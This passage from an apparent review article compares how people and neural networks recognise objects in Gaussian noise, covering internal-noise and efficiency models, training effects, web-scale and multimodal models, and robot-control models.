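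This contrasts with Ford and colleagues' finding that training on white noise alone reduced accuracy on synthetic fog. Jang's network had also trained on cloud-like noise, which resembles fog more closely, but the experiment did not separate the effects of the two kinds of noise. Real fog and snow hide part of the scene and add something to it, so the mixture T = wS + (1 − w)N resembles them more closely than plain added noise does. Thompson cautions that a study with only two types of training noise is a poor basis for general conclusions about how networks handle unfamiliar distortions.

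### A smaller gap for faces

The difference between people and networks also depends on what they have to recognise. In *Investigating the impact of Gaussian noise on face recognition performance for humans*, Jeon, Parde and Tong (2024) showed people photographs of ten celebrities for 200 milliseconds at ten SSNRs and asked them to identify the person in each. They tested the same pictures on a version of AlexNet trained to recognise faces.

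| Task | People's threshold (w) | Network threshold (w) | Noise tolerated by people relative to networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.26 | 0.50 | 2.8 times |
| Faces | 0.17 | 0.25 | 1.6 times |

People and AlexNet both did better with faces than with objects, and the difference was larger for AlexNet. Its threshold for faces was about the same as people's threshold for objects, even though it is one of the oldest networks in these comparisons. Jeon and colleagues point out that face recognition relies more on low spatial frequencies, where white noise does less damage. A network trained on faces may therefore learn to use features that survive noise, even without training on noisy images.

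The photographs in the face task also resemble one another much more than photographs of bears and teapots do, so the network receives eyes and a mouth in roughly the same arrangement each time. The face task had only ten possible answers, compared with 16 for the object task, which raises the accuracy of guessing from 6.25% to 10% and makes a 50% threshold slightly easier to reach.

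## What sets the human threshold: internal noise, practice and viewing time

Jang and colleagues measured a human threshold of 0.255 SSNR in people who had not practised with noisy photographs and who saw each picture only briefly. People may do better with more practice or more viewing time. Vision scientists usually explain the limits on human performance in noise by random variation inside the visual system and incomplete use of the information in the picture.

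### Internal noise

For an ideal observer telling two known images apart, accuracy depends only on D/σ, where D is the distance between the images. D² must therefore grow in proportion to σ² to keep accuracy the same. Vision scientists use a similar squared quantity, the signal energy E, which is the target's squared contrast summed over its area. They plot the energy needed at threshold against N, the power spectral density of the noise. For an ideal observer, this plot is a straight line through the origin.

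People's thresholds also lie on a straight line, but it starts above zero because people need some contrast even on a blank screen. Legge, Kersten and Burgess (1987), in *Contrast Discrimination in Noise*, write it as

E = k(N + N_eq)

N_eq is the observer's equivalent noise, the amount of on-screen noise that would have the same effect as the visual system's internal noise. The slope k is the signal energy the observer needs per unit of total noise. Increasing either raises the threshold. Pelli and Farell know of no exception to this straight-line relation between threshold energy and noise when the noise is white. They trace the full method, which also calculates an ideal observer's threshold for the same task, to Pelli's 1981 dissertation and to work by Burgess and colleagues that year.

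Two measurements are enough to find both constants. If E₀ is the threshold energy on a blank screen and E is the threshold energy in noise of density N, then

k = (E − E₀)/N and N_eq = N × E₀/(E − E₀)

Suppose observer A can recognise an object at 3% of its full contrast on a blank screen, but needs 5% in noise of σ = 0.04. As long as the object and the pixels stay the same size, squared contrast can stand in for E and σ² for N. In units of 0.0001, squared contrast rises from 9 to 25 when the noise variance rises from 0 to 16, so the slope is 16/16 = 1. The equivalent noise has a variance of 9, which is a σ of 0.03.

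Observer B also needs 3% contrast on a blank screen, but has a slope of 4 and an equivalent noise of only σ = 0.015. The formula gives both observers' thresholds at other noise levels.

| σ of the noise on the screen | Contrast A needs | Contrast B needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.01 | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| 0.04 | 5.0% | 8.5% |
| 0.08 | 8.5% | 16.3% |
| 0.16 | 16.3% | 32.1% |
| 0.32 | 32.1% | 64.1% |

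The threshold curve is nearly flat while the noise on the screen is weaker than the viewer's internal noise. It then rises with the on-screen noise, until doubling σ doubles the contrast needed. Allard, Faubert and Pelli illustrate the flat part in *Using Noise to Characterize Vision* with a striped pattern whose contrast increases along one axis and whose noise increases along the other. The edge where the stripes become visible is level at the low-noise end.

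A test on a blank screen cannot distinguish observers A and B, because B's lower internal noise offsets its poorer use of the picture. In strong noise, B needs twice as much contrast as A, or four times the energy.

Pelli and Farell applied the method to letters. The equivalent noise came from the random arrival of light particles at the eye for small letters, and from nerve cells in the visual cortex for large ones. The equivalent noise was about the same whether people had to detect a letter or identify it.

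### Efficiency

Efficiency compares a person with the ideal observer on the same task. Pelli and Farell define it as

efficiency = E_ideal / (E − E₀)

Subtracting E₀ removes the effect of internal noise. An efficiency of 10% means the person does as well as an ideal observer who can use only a tenth of the pixels.

Tjan, Braje and colleagues (1995), in *Human Efficiency for Recognizing 3-D Objects in Luminance Noise*, measured efficiency for four simple objects: a wedge, a cone, a cylinder and a pyramid. Each could appear from eight viewpoints, and people knew all 32 possible pictures in advance. The ideal observer calculates how probable each of the 32 clean pictures is given the noisy image, adds up the probabilities of each object's eight views, and names the object with the highest total.

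People were only 3% to 8% efficient, so they needed about 3.5 to 6 times as much contrast as the ideal observer, which uses all the information in the noisy pictures. Tjan and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the size of the objects, uncertainty about their position, and people's low efficiency at detecting that an object was there at all, and less of it to internal noise. For letters, Pelli and Farell report an efficiency close to 10%.

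Nobody can calculate an ideal observer for unfamiliar photographs, so *Anytime Prediction as a Model of Human Reaction Time* (Kumbhar, Sizikova and colleagues, 2020) compared a person with a noise-trained network at classifying greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The accuracy curves gave an estimated equivalent noise of about σ = 0.04 for the person and 0.5 to 0.6 for the network. The person's accuracy at σ = 0.06 would have roughly matched the network's at σ = 0.75. The person's efficiency, calculated as the ratio of the variances, was (0.06/0.75)² = 0.6% of the network's.

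These figures are very rough. They come from one person, who knew the purpose of the experiment and had at most about a second to answer. The network's tolerance is also hard to believe. Noise below σ = 0.5 had little effect on it, although its training noise went no higher than about 0.15. By comparison, Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was only 62% accurate at 0.25 after training on such noise. One possible explanation is that the program added the noise after rescaling the pixel values, although the paper describes them as running from 0 to 1. If so, the network's σ values would be about four times too large, and the person's relative efficiency would be about 10%.

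The human estimate still suggests that internal noise matters little when external noise is strong. At people's threshold in the 2021 experiment, the noise in the picture had a σ of 0.124. Internal noise of 0.04 would raise the total to √(0.124² + 0.04²) = 0.130. Removing all the internal noise would therefore lower the contrast people needed by only about 5%. A large improvement at this noise level would have to come from higher efficiency.

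### Practice with 800 noisy photographs

Jang and Tong tested whether people can improve with practice. Twenty people trained for four sessions of about an hour each and saw 800 photographs, each only once. As in the 2021 experiment on individual photographs, each object slowly emerged from the noise until the participant stopped the sequence and named it. Participants learned after each trial whether they had been right.

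Over the four sessions, people stopped the sequence at lower and lower SSNRs. Their accuracy stayed at 90% or 91%, so they were not simply taking more risks to earn the bonus for early answers.

Participants took tests before and after training, using photographs they had not seen, each shown for 200 milliseconds. A program adjusted the SSNR from trial to trial to find the level at which each participant would be right 57% of the time. This threshold was significantly lower after training, so people had learned something that applied to new pictures and had not just memorised the 800 old ones.

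Six convolutional networks, including AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, had already learned ImageNet from clean images before they trained on the same 800 photographs at SSNRs from 0.2 to 1. They began with much higher thresholds than people and improved far more. After this training, their thresholds were lower than people's before practice and not significantly different from people's after practice.

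With only six networks and 20 people, the test could have missed a moderate difference. The networks also had much more practice on the same photographs. They went through the set 100 times, at a randomly chosen SSNR each time, while people saw each photograph emerge from the noise once.

### Training on animals or objects

The first experiment had no untrained group, so part of people's improvement could have come from getting used to the test. It also did not show whether they had learned to ignore Gaussian noise in general or to recognise particular kinds of things in it. To address both questions, a second experiment trained 16 people on 400 noisy photographs of animals and another 16 on 400 noisy photographs of objects, such as teapots and jeeps. Both groups took tests on animals and objects.

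| Training | Change on animals | Change on objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, animals | better, in all 16 people | no significant change |
| People, objects | no significant change | better, in 13 of 16 people |
| Standard networks, animals | much better | moderately better |
| Standard networks, objects | moderately better | much better |

General familiarity with the test would have helped with both kinds of picture, so it can't explain the human results. The evidence for specific learning is stronger in the animal group, since the difference in improvement between the two kinds of picture was not quite significant in the object group (p = 0.099).

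Standard networks improved on both kinds, though more on the one they had trained on. Jang and Tong suspected that people did not show the general improvement because they had already gained it from everyday experience of rain, snow and dim light. They therefore first trained the networks on moderate noise, using all 16 categories at SSNRs from 0.6 to 1, until the networks were about as accurate as unpractised people. At full contrast, the strongest of this noise corresponds to a σ of only 0.11. When these networks then trained on strong noise with only animals or only objects, their improvement was specific to the trained kind, as it was in people.

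In VGG-19, general learning occurred mostly in the early layers and specific learning mostly in the later ones. When a standard VGG-19 trained on one kind of picture, its first 12 or so layers became more resistant to noise for both kinds, but from about the 13th layer on, the benefit increasingly favoured the trained kind. When Jang and Tong let only the first four layers change during training, the improvement was mostly general, and when they let only the last seven change, it was mostly specific.

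They conclude that training changed the later, category-related stages of people's visual systems and that the early stages were already well adapted to noise. They inferred this from the network, because the study did not measure brain activity.

### Learned or built in

The experiments show that adults can learn to recognise objects in heavier noise after a few hours of practice, but not how they acquired the robustness they already had. Early visual stages could resist noise because of childhood experience or because evolution produced circuits that filter it from birth. Either way, adults would start out robust and have little general robustness left to gain. The networks trained with moderate noise show that experience is enough to produce the human pattern, but people may have acquired it differently.

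Children have had less experience than adults, so comparing the two can test how much robustness depends on experience. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) ask whether human robustness simply comes from long exposure to distorted images. They describe children as "like small adults but unlike big deep neural networks". This counts against robustness building up slowly over decades, since children should then resemble adults much less. It cannot rule out learning in the first years of life, because even young children have already seen an enormous amount, as Jang and Tong note about their own question.

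### Answering at a beep

Time is the other condition that varies between experiments. *SATBench* measured its effect by controlling when people answered. In its noise experiment, 45 people recruited online classified low-contrast grey photographs into 16 categories. They had to click a category when they heard a beep, which came 500, 900, 1,100, 1,300 or 1,500 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The delay stayed the same for 210 trials in a row so people could get used to it. If someone did not answer within 200 milliseconds of the beep, the program chose a category at random.

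Subramanian and colleagues chose this method because people who can answer whenever they like take longer on hard pictures. Their slow answers then come mostly from hard pictures and their fast answers from easy ones, which hides the benefit of extra time.

Accuracy rose gradually with time at every noise level, but more noise lowered the accuracy people could reach. The rise was about equally steep with and without noise. Across all the conditions, including colour and blur, accuracy ranged from 6.25% (chance) to 75%. People did even better in the 50 practice trials without a beep, although these came first.

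The times include choosing a button, moving the mouse and clicking, as well as seeing the object, and at 500 milliseconds many people could not finish in time. Accuracy near chance at the first beep therefore does not mean that people had failed to recognise the object.

Viewing time can matter much less. In Pelli and Farell's experiments, people identified letters in noise with the same efficiency whether the letters appeared for 60 milliseconds or four seconds. The noise was static, so looking longer gave people no new samples of it to average. Viewing time may matter more for photographs. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* reports that people named 83% of isolated objects correctly after 50 milliseconds and 96% with unlimited viewing time. Those images had no added noise, so the result doesn't show how viewing time affects a noise threshold.

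These results make it harder to compare human thresholds between studies. A person who sees a photograph for 200 milliseconds but can take as long as they like to answer is under less pressure than someone who must click within one second, even though the latter may see the photograph for longer.

### Networks that can answer early or keep going

Most networks perform a fixed amount of computation and give one answer, so they cannot be made to answer at different times, as people were with a beep. *SATBench* therefore used networks that can give five successive answers, each after more computation, and matched these to the five human response times.

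| Network | How it produces successive answers | Match to the human curves |
|---|---|---|
| MSDNet | exits at five depths | poor: rises steeply, then stays almost flat |
| SCAN | four exits, then a combined answer | close in noise, poor in blur |
| ConvRNN | repeats its layers, feeding activity back | poor |
| CNet | passes partial results forward in stages | closest in both noise and blur |

The recurrent network, ConvRNN, was among the worst, which surprised Subramanian and colleagues because researchers often prefer recurrent networks as models of human object recognition. But only CNet was trained to improve its answers gradually, with an objective that tolerated more error in the early ones. A version of CNet without parallel processing also matched people well, so the objective may matter more than the design, and a recurrent network trained with the same objective might do better.

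Even the best networks resembled people more in how their accuracy changed with time than in how much noise they tolerated. CNet matched human accuracy on undistorted pictures, but with noise or blur its best accuracy fell as low as 20% of what people achieved without a time limit, while people's best timed accuracy never fell below 40%. This agrees with the earlier comparisons, since the networks had trained without noise.

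Kumbhar and colleagues had found a much closer match between MSDNet and their one main participant. They trained the network on noise, weakened its early layers, and used a different noise level for the network than for the person. They also adjusted the conversion from computation to milliseconds by eye. Because they had so much freedom to adjust the comparison, a similar curve is weak evidence that the network and the person process images similarly.

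There are still reasons to expect extra processing to help in noise. *A temporal hierarchical feedforward model explains both the time and the accuracy* cites evidence that noisier objects take longer to be represented in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's object recognition pathway, and that decisions about them are slower and less accurate. Feedback from later stages could also let earlier ones use a first guess about the object to separate it from the noise.

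In *GASPnet*, Alamia, Muzellec and colleagues (2025) built a small network that refines its answer over six time steps. Each location has a phase, like the position of a hand on a clock. At each step, locations whose activity seems to belong together move towards the same phase. Connected parts strengthen each other's signals when their phases agree and weaken them when their phases are opposite. This is meant to keep the features of one object together and separate from everything else.

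Alamia and colleagues trained GASPnet and an ordinary one-pass network with about the same number of parameters to name both digits in pictures of two handwritten digits. They trained both networks only on clean pictures, and both were nearly always right on clean test pictures. The researchers then added Gaussian noise at five levels from σ = 0.15 to 0.6. GASPnet's accuracy rose over the time steps, and from the third step on it was significantly higher than the ordinary network's at every noise level.

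However, GASPnet had extra information during training. Masks identified the pixels belonging to each digit, and an additional training objective rewarded giving the two digits different phases. The ordinary network had no such objective. When Alamia and colleagues removed it, GASPnet became less accurate in noise, so the advantage did not come from repeated processing alone. Only GASPnet's final answer was scored during training, which favored being most accurate at the last step.

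Handwritten digits are also much simpler than photographs, and Alamia and colleagues did not test people. After training on noise, the convolutional networks in Jang and Tong's study reached human thresholds on photographs in a single pass. Networks can therefore match human accuracy in Gaussian noise without repeated processing, although repeated processing may help them cope with noise they were not trained on.

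## Models trained on web-scale data: is noise still a shift?

Most of the networks in the earlier experiments learned from ImageNet, whose photographs are mostly clean. A web-scale model learns from hundreds of millions or billions of images from the internet, and some of those are grainy. Its accuracy on noisy test images may therefore come from seeing noise in training, in which case it would be little evidence of how well the model handles unfamiliar kinds of images.

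In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared people with models trained on one million to one billion images. They collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. The best models were more accurate than people on most of the sets. The gap in error consistency remained substantial, although it narrowed in many cases when the training set was 10 to 1,000 times as large.

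### The argument that noise is no longer new

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that common distortions such as noise and blur no longer count as out-of-distribution for models trained on web-scale data. The LAION datasets are public collections of captioned web images, and one of them, LAION-400M, has about 400 million images. If these images already include the distortions in ImageNet-C, a high score on that benchmark is weak evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar distortions.

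Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and for related terms, and easily found similar-looking images, including noisy ones. The collection therefore contains noisy images, but the search doesn't show how many or how strong their noise is. Even a small share could be enough to make a model robust. If one image in 10,000 were visibly noisy, LAION-400M would contain 40,000 of them, about twice the number of photographs that Jang and colleagues used to make VGG-19 robust.

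However, the noise in web images is unlikely to be white, because cameras smooth their pictures and websites shrink and compress them. Compression alone removed most of the advantage of Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network, so training on grainy web photographs might also fail to help with freshly generated Gaussian noise.

The second argument is based on accuracy. The models' average accuracy stayed near or above 60% on ImageNet-C and fell little as severity increased, but it fell much more steeply on LAION-C, the new benchmark that Li and colleagues built. They reason that if models do very well on one test and poorly on another, the harder test is probably less like the models' training data.

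A test can also be harder because it removes more information. Two of the distortions in LAION-C cover 62% to 93% of the object, whereas people are still highly accurate at the strongest noise in ImageNet-C. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C is also a poor measure of accuracy under Gaussian noise, which is only one of its 15 corruptions. If accuracy fell by 30 percentage points on that corruption alone, the average would fall by 2 points.

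Li and colleagues also measured how far each benchmark lies from LAION. They used an image encoder trained with CLIP, a method that teaches a network to match images with their captions. The encoder turns each image into a list of numbers called features. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) then compares the mean features μ and their covariances C in two sets of images:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

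The trace of a matrix is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. The distance is zero when the two sets have the same mean and covariance. The distance was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C, and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C.

ImageNet-C is therefore closer to web images by this measure, but the figure of 40 again combines all the corruptions. Part of it must come from the photographs themselves, since ImageNet has its own selection of objects. Only a comparison with undistorted ImageNet photographs would show how much the corruptions add. The figure also depends on the encoder. If its features hardly change with noise, noisy photographs will appear close to LAION even if LAION contains none.

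The case is strong for mild, everyday noise but much weaker for heavy white noise. A direct test would remove the noisy images from a training set, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy it loses at each σ.

### People and models on unfamiliar distortions

LAION-C contains six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web. Li and colleagues applied each distortion at five levels to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories, producing 131,040 images.

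They tested 20 students in a dark room and excluded one who reported extreme tiredness. The other 19 completed 600 trials each, for a total of 11,400. In each trial, a photograph appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the participant then had 2 seconds to click on a category. The experiment had no noise condition, so it cannot update the estimate of the human noise threshold.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels. The last two columns are for a large vision transformer before and after further training on the same distortions.

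| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | Transformer before | Transformer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small photographs | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Picture redrawn in short vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Shifted strips and colours | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark squares | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 88.2% | 97.8% |
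| Overlapping geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Patches of other photographs ("stickers") | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The best models beat the best people by 18 to 41 percentage points on the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. On the other three distortions, the difference was less than 5 points in either direction. Each person saw about 300 images of a given distortion, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points. These smaller differences could therefore be due to chance.

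Comparing the best model with the best person also favors the models. Each participant saw two distortions, so the best person for each distortion came from a group of about six, while the best model came from a list of 18. But a single model, EVA-G, averaged 67.5% over all six distortions, compared with 47.0% for the average person. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet averaged 19.9%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2%.

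Li and colleagues suspect that the models used the background visible between the stickers, so they may not have recognised the objects themselves better than people did. For example, a model could name a boat from a few patches of water. White noise covers the object and the background equally and leaves no such gaps, so an advantage over people on stickers does not imply one in noise.

### Whether models fail on the same images as people

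Error consistency between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4 according to the main text of *LAION-C*, but from 0.15 to 0.45 according to a figure caption. Li and colleagues conclude that recent models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

The maximum of 1 is too strict a standard here, because people don't all fail on the same images either. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives a value of about 0.39 between people for the 2021 experiments. LAION-C has no such value because only one person saw each image.

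The LAION-C values may also overstate agreement on individual images. Li and colleagues compared each model with a single list of all the human answers from both easy and hard levels. Suppose a person and a model are both right on 95% of the images at an easy level and 10% at a hard one, and their errors within each level are unrelated. Their error consistency is 0 at each level but 0.72 when the two levels are combined, because both fail mostly on the hard images.

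### Checking that the images can still be recognised

Li and colleagues checked whether the distorted images still contained enough information to name the object. They took a vision transformer pretrained on about two billion LAION images and fine-tuned it on more than 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the LAION-C distortions.

Its accuracy rose on every distortion and barely changed on clean photographs, falling from 99.8% to 99.2%. The gains were largest at high distortion levels. With the strongest vertical lines, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. These images still contained information about the label that the original model had failed to use, though some of it may have been in the background.

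The result sets a minimum for how much information remains, since better training might recover more. For the densest stickers, the fine-tuned transformer was right only about 14% of the time, not far above the 6.25% expected from guessing, so those images may retain little useful information. The paper's two results tables give different values for the stickers and geometric shapes, so the improvement on these distortions is less certain.

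### Noise as a controlled amount

Whether noise is a shift depends on the images a model was trained on. Experimenters can still plot accuracy against σ, find a threshold and compare it with the human one, because the scale of σ is the same however much noise the training set contained.

If a network trained only on clean images has a high noise threshold, it can generalise to an unfamiliar distortion. A web-scale model with the same threshold may only have learned to handle noise in training. The same uncertainty applies to people, whose robustness may also be learned.

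Noise in the training data does not guarantee robustness. If one training image in 1,000 is noisy, a model that gets every noisy image wrong loses only 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy, so training puts little pressure on it to improve on those images. A test set made up entirely of noisy images is also still a distribution shift in the strict sense, because such images are rare in the training set.

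Web-scale training data probably contains fewer images at higher noise levels, because people seldom post photographs in which they cannot make anything out. A model may have seen many images with noise similar to σ = 0.05 and almost none with noise similar to σ = 0.5. Its accuracy curve could then measure performance on familiar kinds of images at low σ and generalisation at high σ.

### Multimodal models in 2026

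*Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercially hosted vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. The test used 680 computer-drawn pictures of scenes such as gears, stacked blocks and mazes. Each picture came with five questions, from counting objects to predicting what would happen if one were removed.

Jawaid and colleagues added grey Gaussian noise with σ of 15, 25 and 40 on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 0.06, 0.10 and 0.16 on the 0-to-1 scale, and clipped the result. Each picture had the same noise pattern at every level, and only the strength changed. The table shows five of the ten models.

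| Model | No noise | σ = 0.06 | σ = 0.10 | σ = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.1% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 64.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.4% | 59.9% | 58.6% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 50.9% | 51.0% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.2% | 39.3% | 40.1% | 39.1% |
| Inkling | 38.7% | 36.8% | 35.7% | 34.4% |

Claude Opus 5 lost the most accuracy, 6.1 points, and was the second most accurate model without noise. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost almost none. Jawaid and colleagues conclude that noise does not cause most of the models' reasoning errors, and warn against using the small differences to rank models by robustness.

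Small losses in accuracy can still matter for the weaker models. In the main experiment, always giving the most common answer to each type of question would have scored about 34%. If that baseline also applies to the noise test, Inkling started less than 5 points above it and lost nearly all of that advantage at σ = 0.16, while Claude Opus 5 lost about a fifth of its advantage.

The noise was also fairly weak. Its highest σ, 0.16, is below the middle level of ImageNet-C and about a third of the human threshold that Jang and colleagues measured. It is slightly above the average threshold of the older networks in that study, 0.145, so the current models held up at a level where those networks named fewer than half the objects correctly. But the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, because diagrams have bold lines and large flat areas, which survive averaging better than fur or feathers.

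*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight vision-language models describe scientific charts, and also found that noise had little effect. GPT-5.2 scored 91.6 out of 100 on the original charts and 91.3 on noisy ones. Rotating the charts lowered the models' scores far more, by an average of 19.4 points.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions*, Velayuthan and Tavakkoli (2025) tested older captioning models on a much wider range of Gaussian noise, with σ from 0.1 to 1.0, along with other distortions. They scored the models' captions by their similarity to captions people had written for the clean photographs, and found strong JPEG compression and motion blur especially harmful.

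None of these three studies compares the models with people on the same noisy images. Jawaid and colleagues inspected examples of each kind of picture at each noise level and judged them all readable, but did not measure human accuracy. The results therefore do not show whether current multimodal models tolerate as much Gaussian noise as people when naming objects. Finding out would require testing both on the same photographs, with σ up to at least the human threshold of about 0.5.

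### Robots under stronger noise

Robot-control models have been tested with stronger noise, and most failed at the highest level. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot arm. In *StableVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five such models in LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of tasks. Each group score comes from 500 attempts.

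Fu and colleagues used the ImageNet-C corruptions at severities 3 to 5, for which σ is 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. The table averages the success rates over the four groups.

| Model | Parameters | No noise | σ = 0.18 | σ = 0.26 | σ = 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7 billion | 70% | 23% | 1% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | 96% | 87% | 70% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 3 billion | 97% | 95% | 85% | 31% |
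| VLA-Adapter | 0.5 billion | 96% | 86% | 60% | 15% |
| StableVLA | 0.5 billion | 97% | 92% | 79% | 54% |

π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, shows how misleading a test at moderate noise can be. It lost hardly anything at σ = 0.18, but at σ = 0.38 it succeeded in only 29.8%, 58.4%, 21.6% and 13.0% of attempts in the four groups. The lowest figure is for long tasks with several stages.

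A small loss of visual accuracy can cause a large drop in a robot's success rate, because the robot has to get many movements right in a row. If every movement had a 98% chance of success and a task needed 50 of them, the robot would complete the task only 36% of the time. This may be one reason, besides the stronger noise, why these models appear so much more fragile than the ones that answered questions about diagrams.

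Robot-control models usually keep a pre-trained vision encoder unchanged and pass its features through a small connecting network to the part that plans the movements. Fu and colleagues found that much of the damage appeared in this connecting network, so the encoder may not be the main weakness. StableVLA replaces VLA-Adapter's connecting network with one that compares feature channels across the image and suppresses those that vary independently of the others, as noise tends to do.

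This raised average success at σ = 0.38 from 15% to 54% without any noisy training images. A robust encoder is therefore of limited use if later parts of the system cannot handle the remaining disturbance. But Fu and colleagues chose some of StableVLA's settings separately for each group of tasks, so the new design may not account for the whole improvement.

Tests on real robots also added Gaussian noise to the camera images before the model received them. They used severities 2 to 4 because preliminary tests at high severity had caused catastrophic failures in the existing models. Averaged over these levels, π0.5's success rate fell from 100% to 37% at picking up and placing objects, and from 80% to 17% at packing a doll into a box. StableVLA's fell from 80% to 50% and from 60% to 43% on the same tasks. With only ten attempts per task at each setting, these figures are imprecise, but π0.5's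 losses are too large to be chance. They are also much larger than its losses in the simulator at σ = 0.18 and 0.26, so a simulated noise curve may underestimate the losses on a real robot.

### Classifiers that learn by removing noise

Images with added Gaussian noise are the normal training input for diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise. Each training step adds noise σz to an image x, with the strength σ chosen at random from a range that runs from barely visible noise to almost pure noise. The network receives the noisy image, σ and a description of the image, and learns to predict the noise pattern z.

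Such a network can also classify images. The program adds noise to a test image and has the network predict that noise once for each possible label y. The correct label should help the network separate the object from the noise, so the program picks the label with the smallest average error:

chosen label = the y that minimises the average of |z − f(x + σz, σ, y)|²

Here f is the network's prediction, and the average is over many noise patterns. This is slow because every label needs its own set of predictions.

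If the test image is already noisy, the total noise is stronger than the σ given to the network. The mismatch is smaller when the added noise is much stronger than the noise already in the image. Some diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion, add the noise to a compressed version of the image instead of its pixels. Gaussian noise in the pixels therefore differs from the Gaussian noise these models were trained to remove.

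In a study of human and machine vision, Chang Ortega and colleagues compared the models they trained with Stable Diffusion and Imagen, two diffusion models that generate images from text. Both had higher error consistency with people on distorted images than any model the study trained. Stable Diffusion and Imagen had also learned from much more data and from language, so this does not show that learning to remove noise was responsible.

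Some of the human-like behaviour of generative models also has a simpler explanation. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite Wolff and colleagues (2026), who found that removing fine detail from an ordinary classifier's input reproduces part of this behaviour. Removing this detail can also make a classifier slightly more robust to Gaussian noise without any generative training, as Yin and colleagues' low-pass filter did.

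The main experiment separated the training objective from the data and the network's design. Ordinary, or discriminative, training teaches a classifier the probability of each label given an image, p(y|x). Generative training teaches it how probable the image itself is, p(x). Chang Ortega and colleagues used joint energy-based models, in which one network learns both, since

log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

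They trained 11 versions with different weights on the two terms, from purely discriminative (α = 0) to purely generative (α = 1). This changes the objective while keeping the architecture and training images the same, although these are not diffusion models.

On the distorted images from the 2018 Tübingen experiments, a mixture of the two objectives gave the highest error consistency with people. A mixture also did best on the study's five other measures of similarity to people, with the best α between about 0.3 and 0.8. The poor result for purely generative training is unsurprising, because the tests require category names and that version never learned them. Compared with no generative training (α = 0), some generative training made the model's errors more like people's even though it saw no additional photographs, so larger training sets are not the only way to narrow the gap in error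 consistency. The experiment combined its distortions into one score, so it is unclear how much of the improvement occurred under noise.
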